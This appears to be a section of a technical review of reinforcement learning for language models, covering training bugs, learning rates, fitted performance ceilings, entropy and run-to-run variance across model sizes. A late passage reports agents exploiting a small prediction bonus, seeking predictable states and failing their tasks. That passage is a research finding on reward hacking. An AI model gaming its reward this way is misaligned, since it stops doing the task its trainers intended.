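Sometimes a small model fails to learn because the software is not training it properly. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on stories, news articles and encyclopedia text. They used PPO, and the reward came from a second network, a reward model, that had learned to prefer intact passages over damaged ones. They describe three failures:

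- **Frozen weights.** Some versions of a common training library marked the LoRA weights as fixed. The model generated text and the program computed a loss, but nothing changed. Haque and colleagues solved this by merging the earlier LoRA weights into the model and attaching a new, trainable set.
- **Numerical overflow.** PPO calculates the ratio between two probabilities by subtracting their logarithms. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format, small differences between logarithms get lost in rounding. In models below 200 million parameters, some ratios exceeded one million within the first few steps. Switching to 32-bit numbers and skipping batches with extreme ratios prevented this.
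- **Collapse from reward-model error.** The reward model sometimes gave extreme scores, which pushed the policy toward incoherent text. Haque and colleagues standardized the rewards, limited them to between −3 and 3, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced invalid numbers.

The first failure is especially misleading because a model that is too small to learn would also produce a flat training curve. The explanation of the second failure is probably incomplete. A ratio of one million requires a difference of 13.8 between the log-probabilities, but bfloat16 values near −10 are only about 0.06 apart. Rounding may have started the problem, but something else, such as a series of bad updates, must have amplified it. Khatri and colleagues found that precision also matters at 8 billion parameters. The third failure is less relevant to tasks with verifiable rewards, where the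 score is usually 0 or 1.

To test the fixes, Haque and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on stories in three ways. The ordinary setup produced no change in reward. Making the weights trainable without the other fixes caused a numerical failure in the first small batch. Only the full set of fixes made training stable enough to finish, and even then the model's reward did not improve. The test supports the diagnosis of frozen weights, but it does not separate the effects of the other fixes.

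Haque and colleagues propose that success depends on two things other than size: the model must already write fluently, and the reward must distinguish good text from bad. They measure fluency by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model chooses between at each token. Lower perplexity means greater fluency, and they recommend a maximum of about 20.

| Starting perplexity | Runs | Clear gains | Clear losses | Range of reward changes |
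|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 8 | 3 | 0 | −0.26 to +1.36 |
| Above 20 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −1.04 to +0.04 |

The 15 runs fit the idea that a fluent start helps, but three of the eight fluent models did not improve at all, so fluency is not enough. A poor reward could explain those three cases, but the evaluation does not separately measure how well each reward model distinguishes good text from bad, so this half of the hypothesis is hard to test.

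The results are weaker evidence against size as the explanation. All three clear gains came from the two largest models, with 360 and 410 million parameters, and none of the nine runs with smaller models produced one. On the story data, models with 135 and 410 million parameters had almost the same perplexity, 7.0 and 6.5. After training, the smaller model beat its untrained version an estimated 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the larger one. But size does not explain everything, since the 410-million-parameter model also had the only clear loss, on encyclopedia text.

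The larger models differed in more than size. They had more trainable LoRA weights, and probably better reward models, since each reward model started from the language model it would score. There was only one run for each combination of model and data, and the threshold of 20 was drawn from the same 15 results it is used to explain. One of the three clear gains has a p-value of about 0.02, which is not convincing across 15 comparisons. Fluency and a useful reward may well matter more than size in this range, but this experiment cannot establish that.

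### Whether one learning rate suits every size

Tan and colleagues used a single learning rate of 1e-6, which may have favored their larger models. Few studies directly show how the best learning rate for reinforcement learning varies with model size. Qiu and colleagues provide some of this evidence from Countdown, where they tested two learning rates and two strengths of the penalty for diverging from the original model. The table shows the learning rate from the best combination.

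| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1e-5 | 1e-6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1e-6 | 1e-6 |

With GRPO, the two largest models did best at the lower rate, while four of the five smaller ones did best at the higher rate. If the same were true of Tan and colleagues' task, their shared rate would have put the smallest models at a disadvantage. With PPO, however, the pattern reverses within the Qwen family. The two rates also differ by a factor of ten, so the best value for any of these models could lie between or outside them.

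The best learning rate depends on the task as well as the model's size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best on Countdown at 1e-6, but when Qiu and colleagues used GRPO to make its answers shorter, rates of 2e-6 and 3e-6 barely changed its rewards. A rate of 5e-6 worked much better, though without a strong enough penalty for diverging from the original model, it sometimes led the model to produce short strings of meaningless symbols.

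There is more detailed evidence for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This evidence is indirect because DPO does not sample new answers during training, so a shortage of successes does not affect it in the same way. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested many settings on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On chat benchmarks, the estimated best learning rate rose as model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, then fell for larger models.

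Mahadik and colleagues also ranked the same nine combinations of learning rate and penalty strength at every model size. The rankings were similar for the two smallest models, with a correlation of 0.70, and for the three models from 4 billion parameters upward, with correlations from 0.48 to 0.82. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, so settings that worked well for small models tended to work badly for large ones. When they judged the models on all the benchmarks together, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst of the nine at 4 billion.

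A bad choice of settings can lower performance by more than the training raises it. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, a rating system based on head-to-head comparisons, while the training improved the model by 176 points. Each setting had only one training run, and changing the training data also changed the best settings for the larger models, so the exact values are unlikely to carry over to reinforcement learning.

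Using the same learning rate for every model size could therefore distort a comparison between sizes, and the limited GRPO evidence suggests that 1e-6 may be too low for small models. But the learning rate is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Qiu and colleagues tried four GRPO settings, including the higher rate, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the best result on Countdown was only 0.5%.

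## Whether one model's ceiling moves when the training recipe changes

A better learning rate may only bring a model to the same final score sooner, so checking whether the ceiling moves is a stricter test of the recipe explanation. If the model sets the ceiling, changing only the recipe should not raise it. Khatri and colleagues compared recipes this way, mainly on one 8-billion-parameter model, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total.

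### Adding and removing parts of a recipe

The experiments started from a baseline similar to GRPO and changed one part at a time. Each version trained for about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or longer if it stayed stable.

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. One program generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, so the probability ratio used in clipping is slightly wrong even before the weights change. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by computing the output layer, which produces the token probabilities, in 32-bit precision in both programs. The fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

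The loss function also affected the ceiling. The baseline used DAPO's clipped loss. CISPO, which still uses tokens past the clipping limit but caps their weight, and GSPO, which calculates one importance ratio for the whole answer, both had much higher fitted ceilings. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit raised its ceiling up to a point, then lowered it.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then varied the batch size (the number of answers per update), the maximum answer length, and the number of rollouts per prompt.

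| Version of ScaleRL | Fitted ceiling A | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch of 768, 14,000 tokens, 16 rollouts | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 512 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 8 rollouts per prompt | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 24 rollouts per prompt | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 0.595 | 2,936 |

The larger batch and the longer answers each raised the ceiling by 0.035, but both needed more than four times as much compute to reach half their gain. Part of the benefit of longer answers may come from letting the model finish solutions it would otherwise have to cut short, rather than from learning to reason better.

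The same study also offers evidence that the ceiling barely moves. Khatri and colleagues took the full recipe, reverted one part at a time to its baseline, and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings matched to within the error margin of about 0.02. Even the lower precision and the DAPO loss, which had seemed so harmful earlier, made little difference to the ceiling. The DAPO loss mainly slowed the approach to it, with a steepness B of 1.77 instead of 2.01.

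These results are compatible if several parts of the recipe protect against the same failure. Khatri and colleagues found that 32-bit precision helps most with losses like those of GRPO and DAPO, which are sensitive to numerical errors. Those errors probably do less damage with a less sensitive loss, so either that loss or 32-bit precision may be enough by itself. Removing one part at a time cannot show what happens when both are missing.

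A poor recipe can therefore keep a model well below the level it could reach. But once the recipe was good, most changes to the algorithm hardly moved the ceiling. Every version of ScaleRL in the table is also below the larger Llama 4 Scout's 0.710, so these changes did not close the gap between the two models.

### How precise the ceilings are

The error margin comes from three repeats of ScaleRL. Their fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, which Khatri and colleagues rounded up to 0.02. The increase from 0.52 to 0.61 is far larger than that margin. But the repeats used the stable final recipe, and the less stable baseline may vary more.

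The increases of 0.035 are less certain, because two equal ceilings could appear 0.03 apart if one estimate were 0.015 too low and the other 0.015 too high. Khatri and colleagues treat the different numbers of rollouts per prompt as equivalent, although those ceilings span 0.025. Better scores on separate benchmarks make the benefits of larger batches and longer answers more believable.

Three runs also give only a rough estimate of the variation. If the ceilings are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the observed value.

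### Longer training at 1.5 billion parameters

Small models have also improved after they seemed to stop learning. According to Khatri and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched larger ones on some benchmarks after about 16,000 GPU-hours of training with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a method from NVIDIA.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on the same approach, describes training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. Training took eight successive runs. When scores fell or stopped rising, the researchers often reset the optimizer and replaced the frozen reference model with a more recent copy of the policy. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty for diverging can dominate the updates, and switching to a newer copy removes most of that penalty.

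The second run is the clearest evidence that a reset helps. The first run had become unstable, and simply extending it caused a sharp drop on a programming benchmark. After a reset with no other change to the setup, scores started rising again. In later runs, the researchers also added data, doubled the number of rollouts and allowed longer answers, so it is harder to tell which change helped.

The whole program raised average scores by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

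ProRL itself eventually reached a plateau. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, argue that the cause was too little exploration, not a limit of the model. In their analysis of a single update, learning from the sampled tokens always moves probability toward correct ones. The update also changes the probabilities of tokens that the model did not sample, and this can reduce the chance of a correct but rare option. The expected size of this side effect, for a token with probability p and N samples, depends on

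p² · (1 − p)^N

A token with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of never appearing in 16 samples, but only a 0.6% chance in 512. More rollouts therefore reduce the side effect.

To test this on a real model, Liu and colleagues took a ProRL checkpoint after 3,000 steps and continued training with either 16 or 512 rollouts per prompt.

| Continued training | Extra hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
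|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 rollouts | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The scores kept rising with 512 rollouts, so the plateau was not a fixed limit. At equal compute, the improvement was small, averaging a third of a percentage point over more than 10,000 problems. A paired test gave a p-value below one in a million, so chance differences between problems are unlikely to explain it. The test does not account for variance between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

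The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. With 16 rollouts per prompt, each step used 512 prompts and 8,192 answers. With 512 rollouts, it used 128 prompts and 65,536 answers, so the batch was eight times larger. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger batch raised the ceiling, while changing the rollouts per prompt within a fixed batch made little difference. The larger batch could therefore explain the improvement just as well as broader exploration of each problem.

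### A simpler recipe and a better starting model

ICLR Blogposts' *JustRL* describes a much simpler approach. It uses GRPO with fixed settings, eight rollouts per prompt, and no resets or penalty for diverging from a reference model. It adds only a higher upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. The researchers applied the same settings to two distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters each.

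The table compares the results with those of other recipes. All scores are percentages.

| Starting model | Recipe | AIME 2024 | Average of nine mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 29.9 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 40.2 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | ProRL, version 2 | 51.9 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | JustRL | 52.6 | 54.9 |
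| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | None | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | QuestA | 71.6 | 63.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | JustRL | 69.7 | 64.3 |

The article's training curves show higher AIME scores than its table. In the curves, the first model rises from 28% to 58% and the second finishes above 70%. Some of this difference may be noise. When training of the first model continued, its AIME score ranged from 51.2% to 54.1% across four checkpoints less than 500 steps apart.

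JustRL and ProRL started from the same model and finished within two points of each other on average, although their methods were very different. JustRL needed about half as many tokens as ProRL, by an estimate that assumes every answer ran to the maximum length. DeepScaleR scored ten points lower than JustRL, but it also trained on far fewer tokens.

The first model levelled off at an average of about 54% to 55%. The second model was already above that before reinforcement learning and finished about nine points higher under the same recipe. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can therefore exceed the first model's plateau, and changing the starting policy raised the plateau far more than switching from ProRL to JustRL did.

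Changing the recipe can also lower the plateau. When the researchers added a penalty for very long answers, the first model's AIME score levelled off at about 50% instead of 55%. Then adding a more lenient answer checker lowered the plateau to about 45%. Both changes are common in other recipes, and the length penalty had worked well in DAPO.

### Entropy and premature ceilings

The two changes also made the model's outputs much less varied. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token:

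H = average over tokens of −Σ p · log p

The entropy H is a sum over every possible next token. If one token is certain, H is 0, and if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, H is 0.69. Reinforcement learning often reduces entropy because it makes successful answers more likely. Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy early in training "entropy collapse", and it can happen without a collapse in performance.

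Cui and colleagues (2025) proposed an empirical law linking entropy to performance, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is performance, and a and b are constants fitted to the training run. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Under the law, performance rises as this number falls, until only one token is left. At that point H = 0 and exp(H) = 1, so the ceiling is b − a.

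Suppose a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. Performance is 0.44 when H = 0.6 and 0.53 when H = 0.3, and it cannot rise above b − a = 0.60. A model that uses up its entropy in the first few hundred steps would reach this ceiling early, and further training would add almost nothing. If a and b depend only on the model, the ceiling does too, but if a different recipe can change them, the ceiling applies only to a particular combination of model and recipe.

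Low entropy is likely to slow learning, because a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt always gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes a more general result, that entropy limits the size of the gradient.

Preserving entropy sometimes improves performance. In preliminary experiments, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a stronger entropy bonus prevented early collapse and improved test scores. The entropy-control *Recipe* in the documentation for verl, an open-source training library, limits updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. It raised average scores over ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points at 7 billion parameters and 6.4 points at 32 billion.

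The better recipe therefore widened the gap between the two sizes by 4.4 points, contrary to what the recipe explanation predicts. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a general trend.

Entropy is a less reliable guide to the ceiling than the law implies. In the main JustRL run, entropy stayed between about 1.2 and 1.4 while performance rose for thousands of steps, although the law with fixed a and b would predict almost no improvement. In the two less successful versions, entropy fell to between 0.5 and 0.6, and performance levelled off below that of the main run. Low entropy may have restricted learning in those versions, but the runs do not fit a single curve on which performance rises as entropy falls.

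Khatri and colleagues found a similar problem with the law. Their runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had nearly identical entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better results on separate benchmarks. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that performance could improve without entropy falling, and that the relationship between the two depended heavily on the task.

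More entropy does not always improve results. In *Scaling Up RL*, one clipping setting increased entropy without improving performance. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that raising the upper clipping limit prevents entropy collapse but that performance still stalls later. It also warns that very high entropy can obscure the learning signal with noise.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that performance did not follow entropy. One method, GTPO, lost almost all its entropy early but still scored 61% and 71% on a set of competition problems. Clip-Cov, which is designed to preserve entropy, had the best average at 3 billion parameters. But at 7 billion, its accuracy on those problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, so nearly all of them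 failed and most updates had no reward differences to learn from.

### Why a fitted ceiling can be wrong

A fitted ceiling is an extrapolation, and very different ceilings can fit the same early results. The table compares two invented runs that follow the S-shaped curve from Khatri and colleagues, both with a starting pass rate of 0.2 and B = 1.

| Compute C | A = 0.6, Cmid = 10 | A = 0.8, Cmid = 16 | Difference |
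|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.235 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.154 |

The reason is that when C is much smaller than Cmid, the curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) · (C/Cmid)^B

With B = 1, early results mostly determine the ratio (A − R0)/Cmid, which is 0.040 for the first run and 0.0375 for the second, so early in training a higher ceiling with a later midpoint looks almost the same as a lower ceiling with an earlier one.

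Noise makes them even harder to tell apart. Khatri and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 problems, with 16 answers per problem. Random variation in the answers alone can still produce a standard error of up to 0.004, close to the difference of 0.006 at C = 4. Measuring at many points during training helps, but the best solution is to train for longer.

The experiments that removed parts from ScaleRL estimate ceilings more reliably than the first comparisons because their runs got closer to the ceiling. On the standard ScaleRL curve, a run has made about 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% after 8,000 and 97% after 16,000. The first comparisons mostly stopped near the 70% point. The later runs continued to 16,000 GPU-hours, and Khatri and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 8,000 and checked it against the rest. For the same reason, the chess study gave ceilings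 only for its smallest models.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. For the 100,000-hour run, the power law wrongly predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when the fit started at 1,500 hours, but gave 0.74 when it started at 5,000. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times. It was clearly better for this run, and its forecast closely matched the second half of training.

### Testing the forecasts

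Cheng and colleagues tested the method on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained it on mathematics in one run and on mathematics with 5,000 added programming problems in another. They fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued to step 350, which took the total compute to nearly twice the amount used for fitting. One formula was the S-shaped curve. The other was a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling at all:

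R(C) = R0 + B_lin · log(C/C_ref)

B_lin is the slope of the line, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. The two formulas fitted the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off more like the S-shaped curve. Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning.

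Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the similarity. In a simplified model where training shifts probability between reasoning strategies, both formulas closely approximate a short enough stretch of the learning curve. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling exists, let alone that it has a particular value.

Their fitted ceilings show how large the uncertainty can be. They fitted each S-shaped curve twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps. All values in the table are percentages.

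| Run and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling from GPU-hours | Ceiling from steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only, MATH500 | 87.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed, MATH500 | 88.3 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics only, AIME 2024 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.9 |
| Mixed, AIME 2024 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics only, LiveCodeBench | 35.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mixed, LiveCodeBench | 36.7 | 48.5 | 38.0 |

On MATH500, the two runs scored within a point of each other at step 200, but their fitted ceilings were more than nine points apart. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the mixed run's ceiling fell by more than ten points when compute was measured in a different unit. On AIME 2024, the mixed run had already scored above one of its two fitted ceilings. The fitted ceilings of 100% are the highest values the fitting procedure allowed. Cheng and colleagues therefore warn that these numbers do not establish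 long-run limits.

A successful forecast may not settle the question either, because doubling the compute often provides little information about the ceiling. In the invented example, the difference between the two runs grows only from 0.006 at C = 4 to 0.022 at C = 8, although their ceilings are 0.2 apart. The uncertainty is greatest for models that start with a low success rate, because they learn slowly and a run of fixed length covers less of their curve. A low fitted ceiling for a small model is convincing only if the run continued until performance had nearly levelled off, and if other good recipes levelled off at about the same level.

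## Whether larger models vary less from run to run

The claim that larger models train more stably has less evidence behind it than the claims about learning speed and final performance, because testing it means repeating expensive runs. It also combines two claims, one about the few points by which successful runs differ and one about the chance that a run collapses or never starts to improve. A model could be stable in one sense but not the other.

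### Noise from the test itself

Even identical models usually get different scores, because they sample their answers. If a model answers each of n questions once and has a pass rate of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 0.3 on the 30 problems of AIME, this is √(0.21/30) = 0.084, or about 8 points.

The formula assumes that each run draws a new random set of questions. Repeated runs normally use the same questions, which makes the noise smaller because questions the model always or never solves add none. Suppose a model always solves 5 of the 30 problems, solves each of another 8 half the time and never solves the other 17. Its average is still 0.3, but its repeated scores have a standard deviation of only √(8 × 0.25)/30 = 0.047. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the noise when runs are repeated on a fixed set of questions.

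Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this noise directly by testing nine finished models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure is probably the full range of scores, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. They recommend averaging at least ten passes, which would reduce the 8 points above to less than 3.

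The same model's AIME 2024 score also varied across five computing clusters, by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Many of the reported improvements from reinforcement learning at 1.5 billion parameters were within the random variation in the starting model's score.

Large models can also vary from run to run. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter distilled model had a wider range of scores on AIME 2025 than the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But Phi-4-reasoning, which is the same size as Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also had a wide range, so the comparison doesn't show that either size varies less.

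Evaluation noise can easily look like a difference between training runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined how consistently training problems receive the same difficulty label, using 32 sampled answers per problem. It compared lists of problems by Jaccard similarity, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. The similarity was 0.751 between lists from models trained with different seeds and 0.798 between lists from two tests of one fixed model, so about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds (0.202 out of 0.249) appeared without any retraining. Training isn't necessarily responsible for exactly the other 19%, because disagreements of this kind don't simply add up.

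### Repeated runs at different sizes

*Correctness vs Efficiency*, mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence that larger models vary less from run to run. The researchers trained models to solve competitive programming problems, using three seeds for each of three versions of the reward. The standard deviation of pass@1 was at most about 0.5 points at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7 billion. They suggest that smaller models are more sensitive to initialization.

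The difference in spread between the two sizes is small compared with the uncertainty. With three runs at each size, one standard deviation must be more than six times the other for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. Pooling the three versions of the reward lowers the required ratio to about 2.4, and the observed ratio is roughly 2. The scores are averages over ten answers per problem, so on a benchmark of 300 problems, for example, sampling noise alone could produce a standard error of up to 0.9 points, enough to account for most of the spread at either size.

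The two models differed in more than size. The larger was a code model from Meta, while the smaller was a Qwen2.5 base model that the researchers had fine-tuned. The learning rate also took 400 steps to reach its full value for one model and 100 for the other.

Models trained with different seeds can also have about the same overall score but fail in somewhat different ways. Under the strictest reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's overall pass@1 had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points across seeds, while its share of wrong answers on the hard problems had a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

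*QLPO* (2026) provides a second comparison, again with three seeds. GRPO's average score over five benchmarks was 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, and 43.0% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B. The larger model again varied less, but the models come from different families and three seeds are too few to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7. Answer length varied by about 12% of its average at both sizes.

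Tan and colleagues tested a much wider range of sizes within each family. They ran each configuration three times and reported the standard deviation across runs, apparently averaged over training. The table compares this standard deviation with the maximum expected from evaluation noise on their 500 test questions, assuming one answer per question.

| Model | Average failure rate | Spread between repeats (points) | √(p(1 − p)/500) (points) | Ratio |
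|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B base | 94.2% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B base | 91.3% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 85.8% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 71.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B base | 60.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B base | 49.4% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 72B base | 43.6% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | 94.5% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
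| Llama 3.2 3B instruct | 88.4% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 75.0% | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B instruct | 55.0% | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.90 |

Taken at face value, these results contradict the claim. Among the Qwen models, the spread nearly doubles from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the 72-billion-parameter model varies more than the smallest one. For Llama, the spread rises more than fivefold.

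For Qwen, though, p(1 − p) alone accounts for the rise, because scores vary most when a model fails half the time and much less when it fails 94% of the time. Among the base models, the ratio in the last column stays between 0.64 and 0.83 with no clear trend, except at 32 billion parameters. For the instruct versions, it stays between 0.57 and 0.73. Evaluation noise should give values below 1, since every run faced the same questions and a standard deviation from three runs is on average about 11% too low. The Qwen results therefore do not show that size makes training more or less repeatable. Any effect of the seeds on training was too small to distinguish from evaluation noise.

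Run-to-run variation is low at 32 billion parameters, but not at 72 billion or in the 32-billion instruct version, so the low figure is only limited evidence that larger models vary less. Chance is a plausible explanation, since a single comparison of three runs would come out that low by chance about one time in eight. However, the figure is an average over many points in training, which should come out that low less often.

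For Llama, by contrast, the ratio itself rises with size. After subtracting the most that evaluation noise could normally contribute, the 70-billion-parameter model still has an unexplained spread of √(4.2² − 2.2²) = 3.6 points. This is the best evidence that a larger model can vary more, but it comes from only three runs, and one bad run could produce it. If two runs scored the same and the third scored 7.3 points lower, the standard deviation would be 4.2.

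As with learning speed, the result depends on whether the spread is measured in points or relative to the score. The spread is 14% of the average pass rate for the Qwen base model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.5% for the one with 72 billion. For Llama, the figure falls from 14% to 9%. Relative to the score, larger models are steadier in both families, even where their spread in points is wider. This difference between the two measures may be one source of the claim that larger models vary less.

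### Runs that fail altogether

A standard deviation is a poor summary when some runs fail. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle with four seeds. Under ordinary GRPO, two runs ended at 7.7% and the other two at 43% to 47%. The mean was 26.4%, far from the result of any run, and the standard deviation was about 22 points, even though the two successful runs differed by only about 4.

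The order of the training problems affected the results on the same four seeds. No run finished below 19.2% with a fixed progression from easy to hard problems, or below 25.1% with a progression that adapted to the model's results. The instability therefore came at least partly from the training recipe, although one model and four seeds are too few to estimate how often such failures occur.

The starting policy can also matter. Bansal and colleagues found that some seeds never improved when reinforcement learning began from early checkpoints of their 1-billion-parameter model. They compared a good and a bad seed from the checkpoint at 4 billion pretraining tokens. The reward on the training problems rose almost identically in both runs, so it could not be used to identify the bad one. On held-out problems, the bad run's reward stopped rising at about 0.1, the partial credit for putting an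 answer in the right format. Its pass@1 on GSM8K hardly rose, and its pass@32 fell.

The failures disappeared by 10 billion pretraining tokens. The number of parameters stayed the same, so more pretraining was enough to remove them. The failures may have come from the long and variable wait for a first success when the success rate is low, but Bansal and colleagues did not test this. If stability depends strongly on the starting policy, larger models would look more stable in ordinary comparisons because they usually start from better policies. The starting policy cannot be the only cause of instability, though, because the Llama run that collapsed to 0.8% started from the same policy as runs that did not collapse.

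In one study of agents, the larger model was less reliable. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Yu Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that gives a reward only when the agent completes the task. The experiments also trained the models to predict what they would observe after their next action, in one version through a separate supervised loss alongside GRPO.

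| Model | Seed | Success without the added loss | Success with the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | first | 42.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | second | 40.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | third | 48.6% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | first | 45.0% | collapsed to 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | second | not run | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | third | not run | collapsed to 0% |

The scores come from a test of 140 games. At 8 billion parameters, the first seed's success rate fell to zero within 20 steps and stayed there for the remaining 130. The second seed's rate also fell to zero at about the same time, but it recovered and went on to reach the best result of any run with the correct predictions. The third seed's rate was 72% before it fell to zero at around step 85.

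At 4 billion parameters, training the model on shuffled or random text worked at least as well as training it on the correct predictions, so the gain came from the extra update itself, not from better prediction. At 8 billion parameters, shuffled predictions also worked well (79.3%) and caused no collapse. Halving the weight of the added loss prevented the collapse in the first seed. Size alone did not determine the outcome, since changing the recipe kept the same model stable.

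Six runs are also too few to show that the larger model is more fragile. If both sizes were equally likely to collapse and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be 8-billion-parameter runs one time in five.

The other version of the experiment gave the agent a small bonus for improving its predictions. Every run that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed in ALFWorld, at every model size. The cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. Suppose four attempts all fail the task and receive bonuses of 0, 0, 0 and 0.01. The standard deviation is 0.0043, so the last attempt gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it alone had completed the task. The model learns to seek predictable situations and succeeds less often, which produces more groups in which only the bonus determines the advantage. Removing the division raised the 4-billion-parameter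 model's success rate from about 0% to 51.6%, level with ordinary training.

Yu Wang predicted that the smallest model would collapse first and the largest last. All three models collapsed, so larger size did not prevent the failure. The success rate first reached zero at step 30 with 1.7 billion parameters, step 85 with 4 billion and step 65 with 8 billion. The order of the last two may mean little, because the 4-billion-parameter model collapsed anywhere between steps 80 and 135 depending on the group size.

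### Instability in mixture-of-experts models

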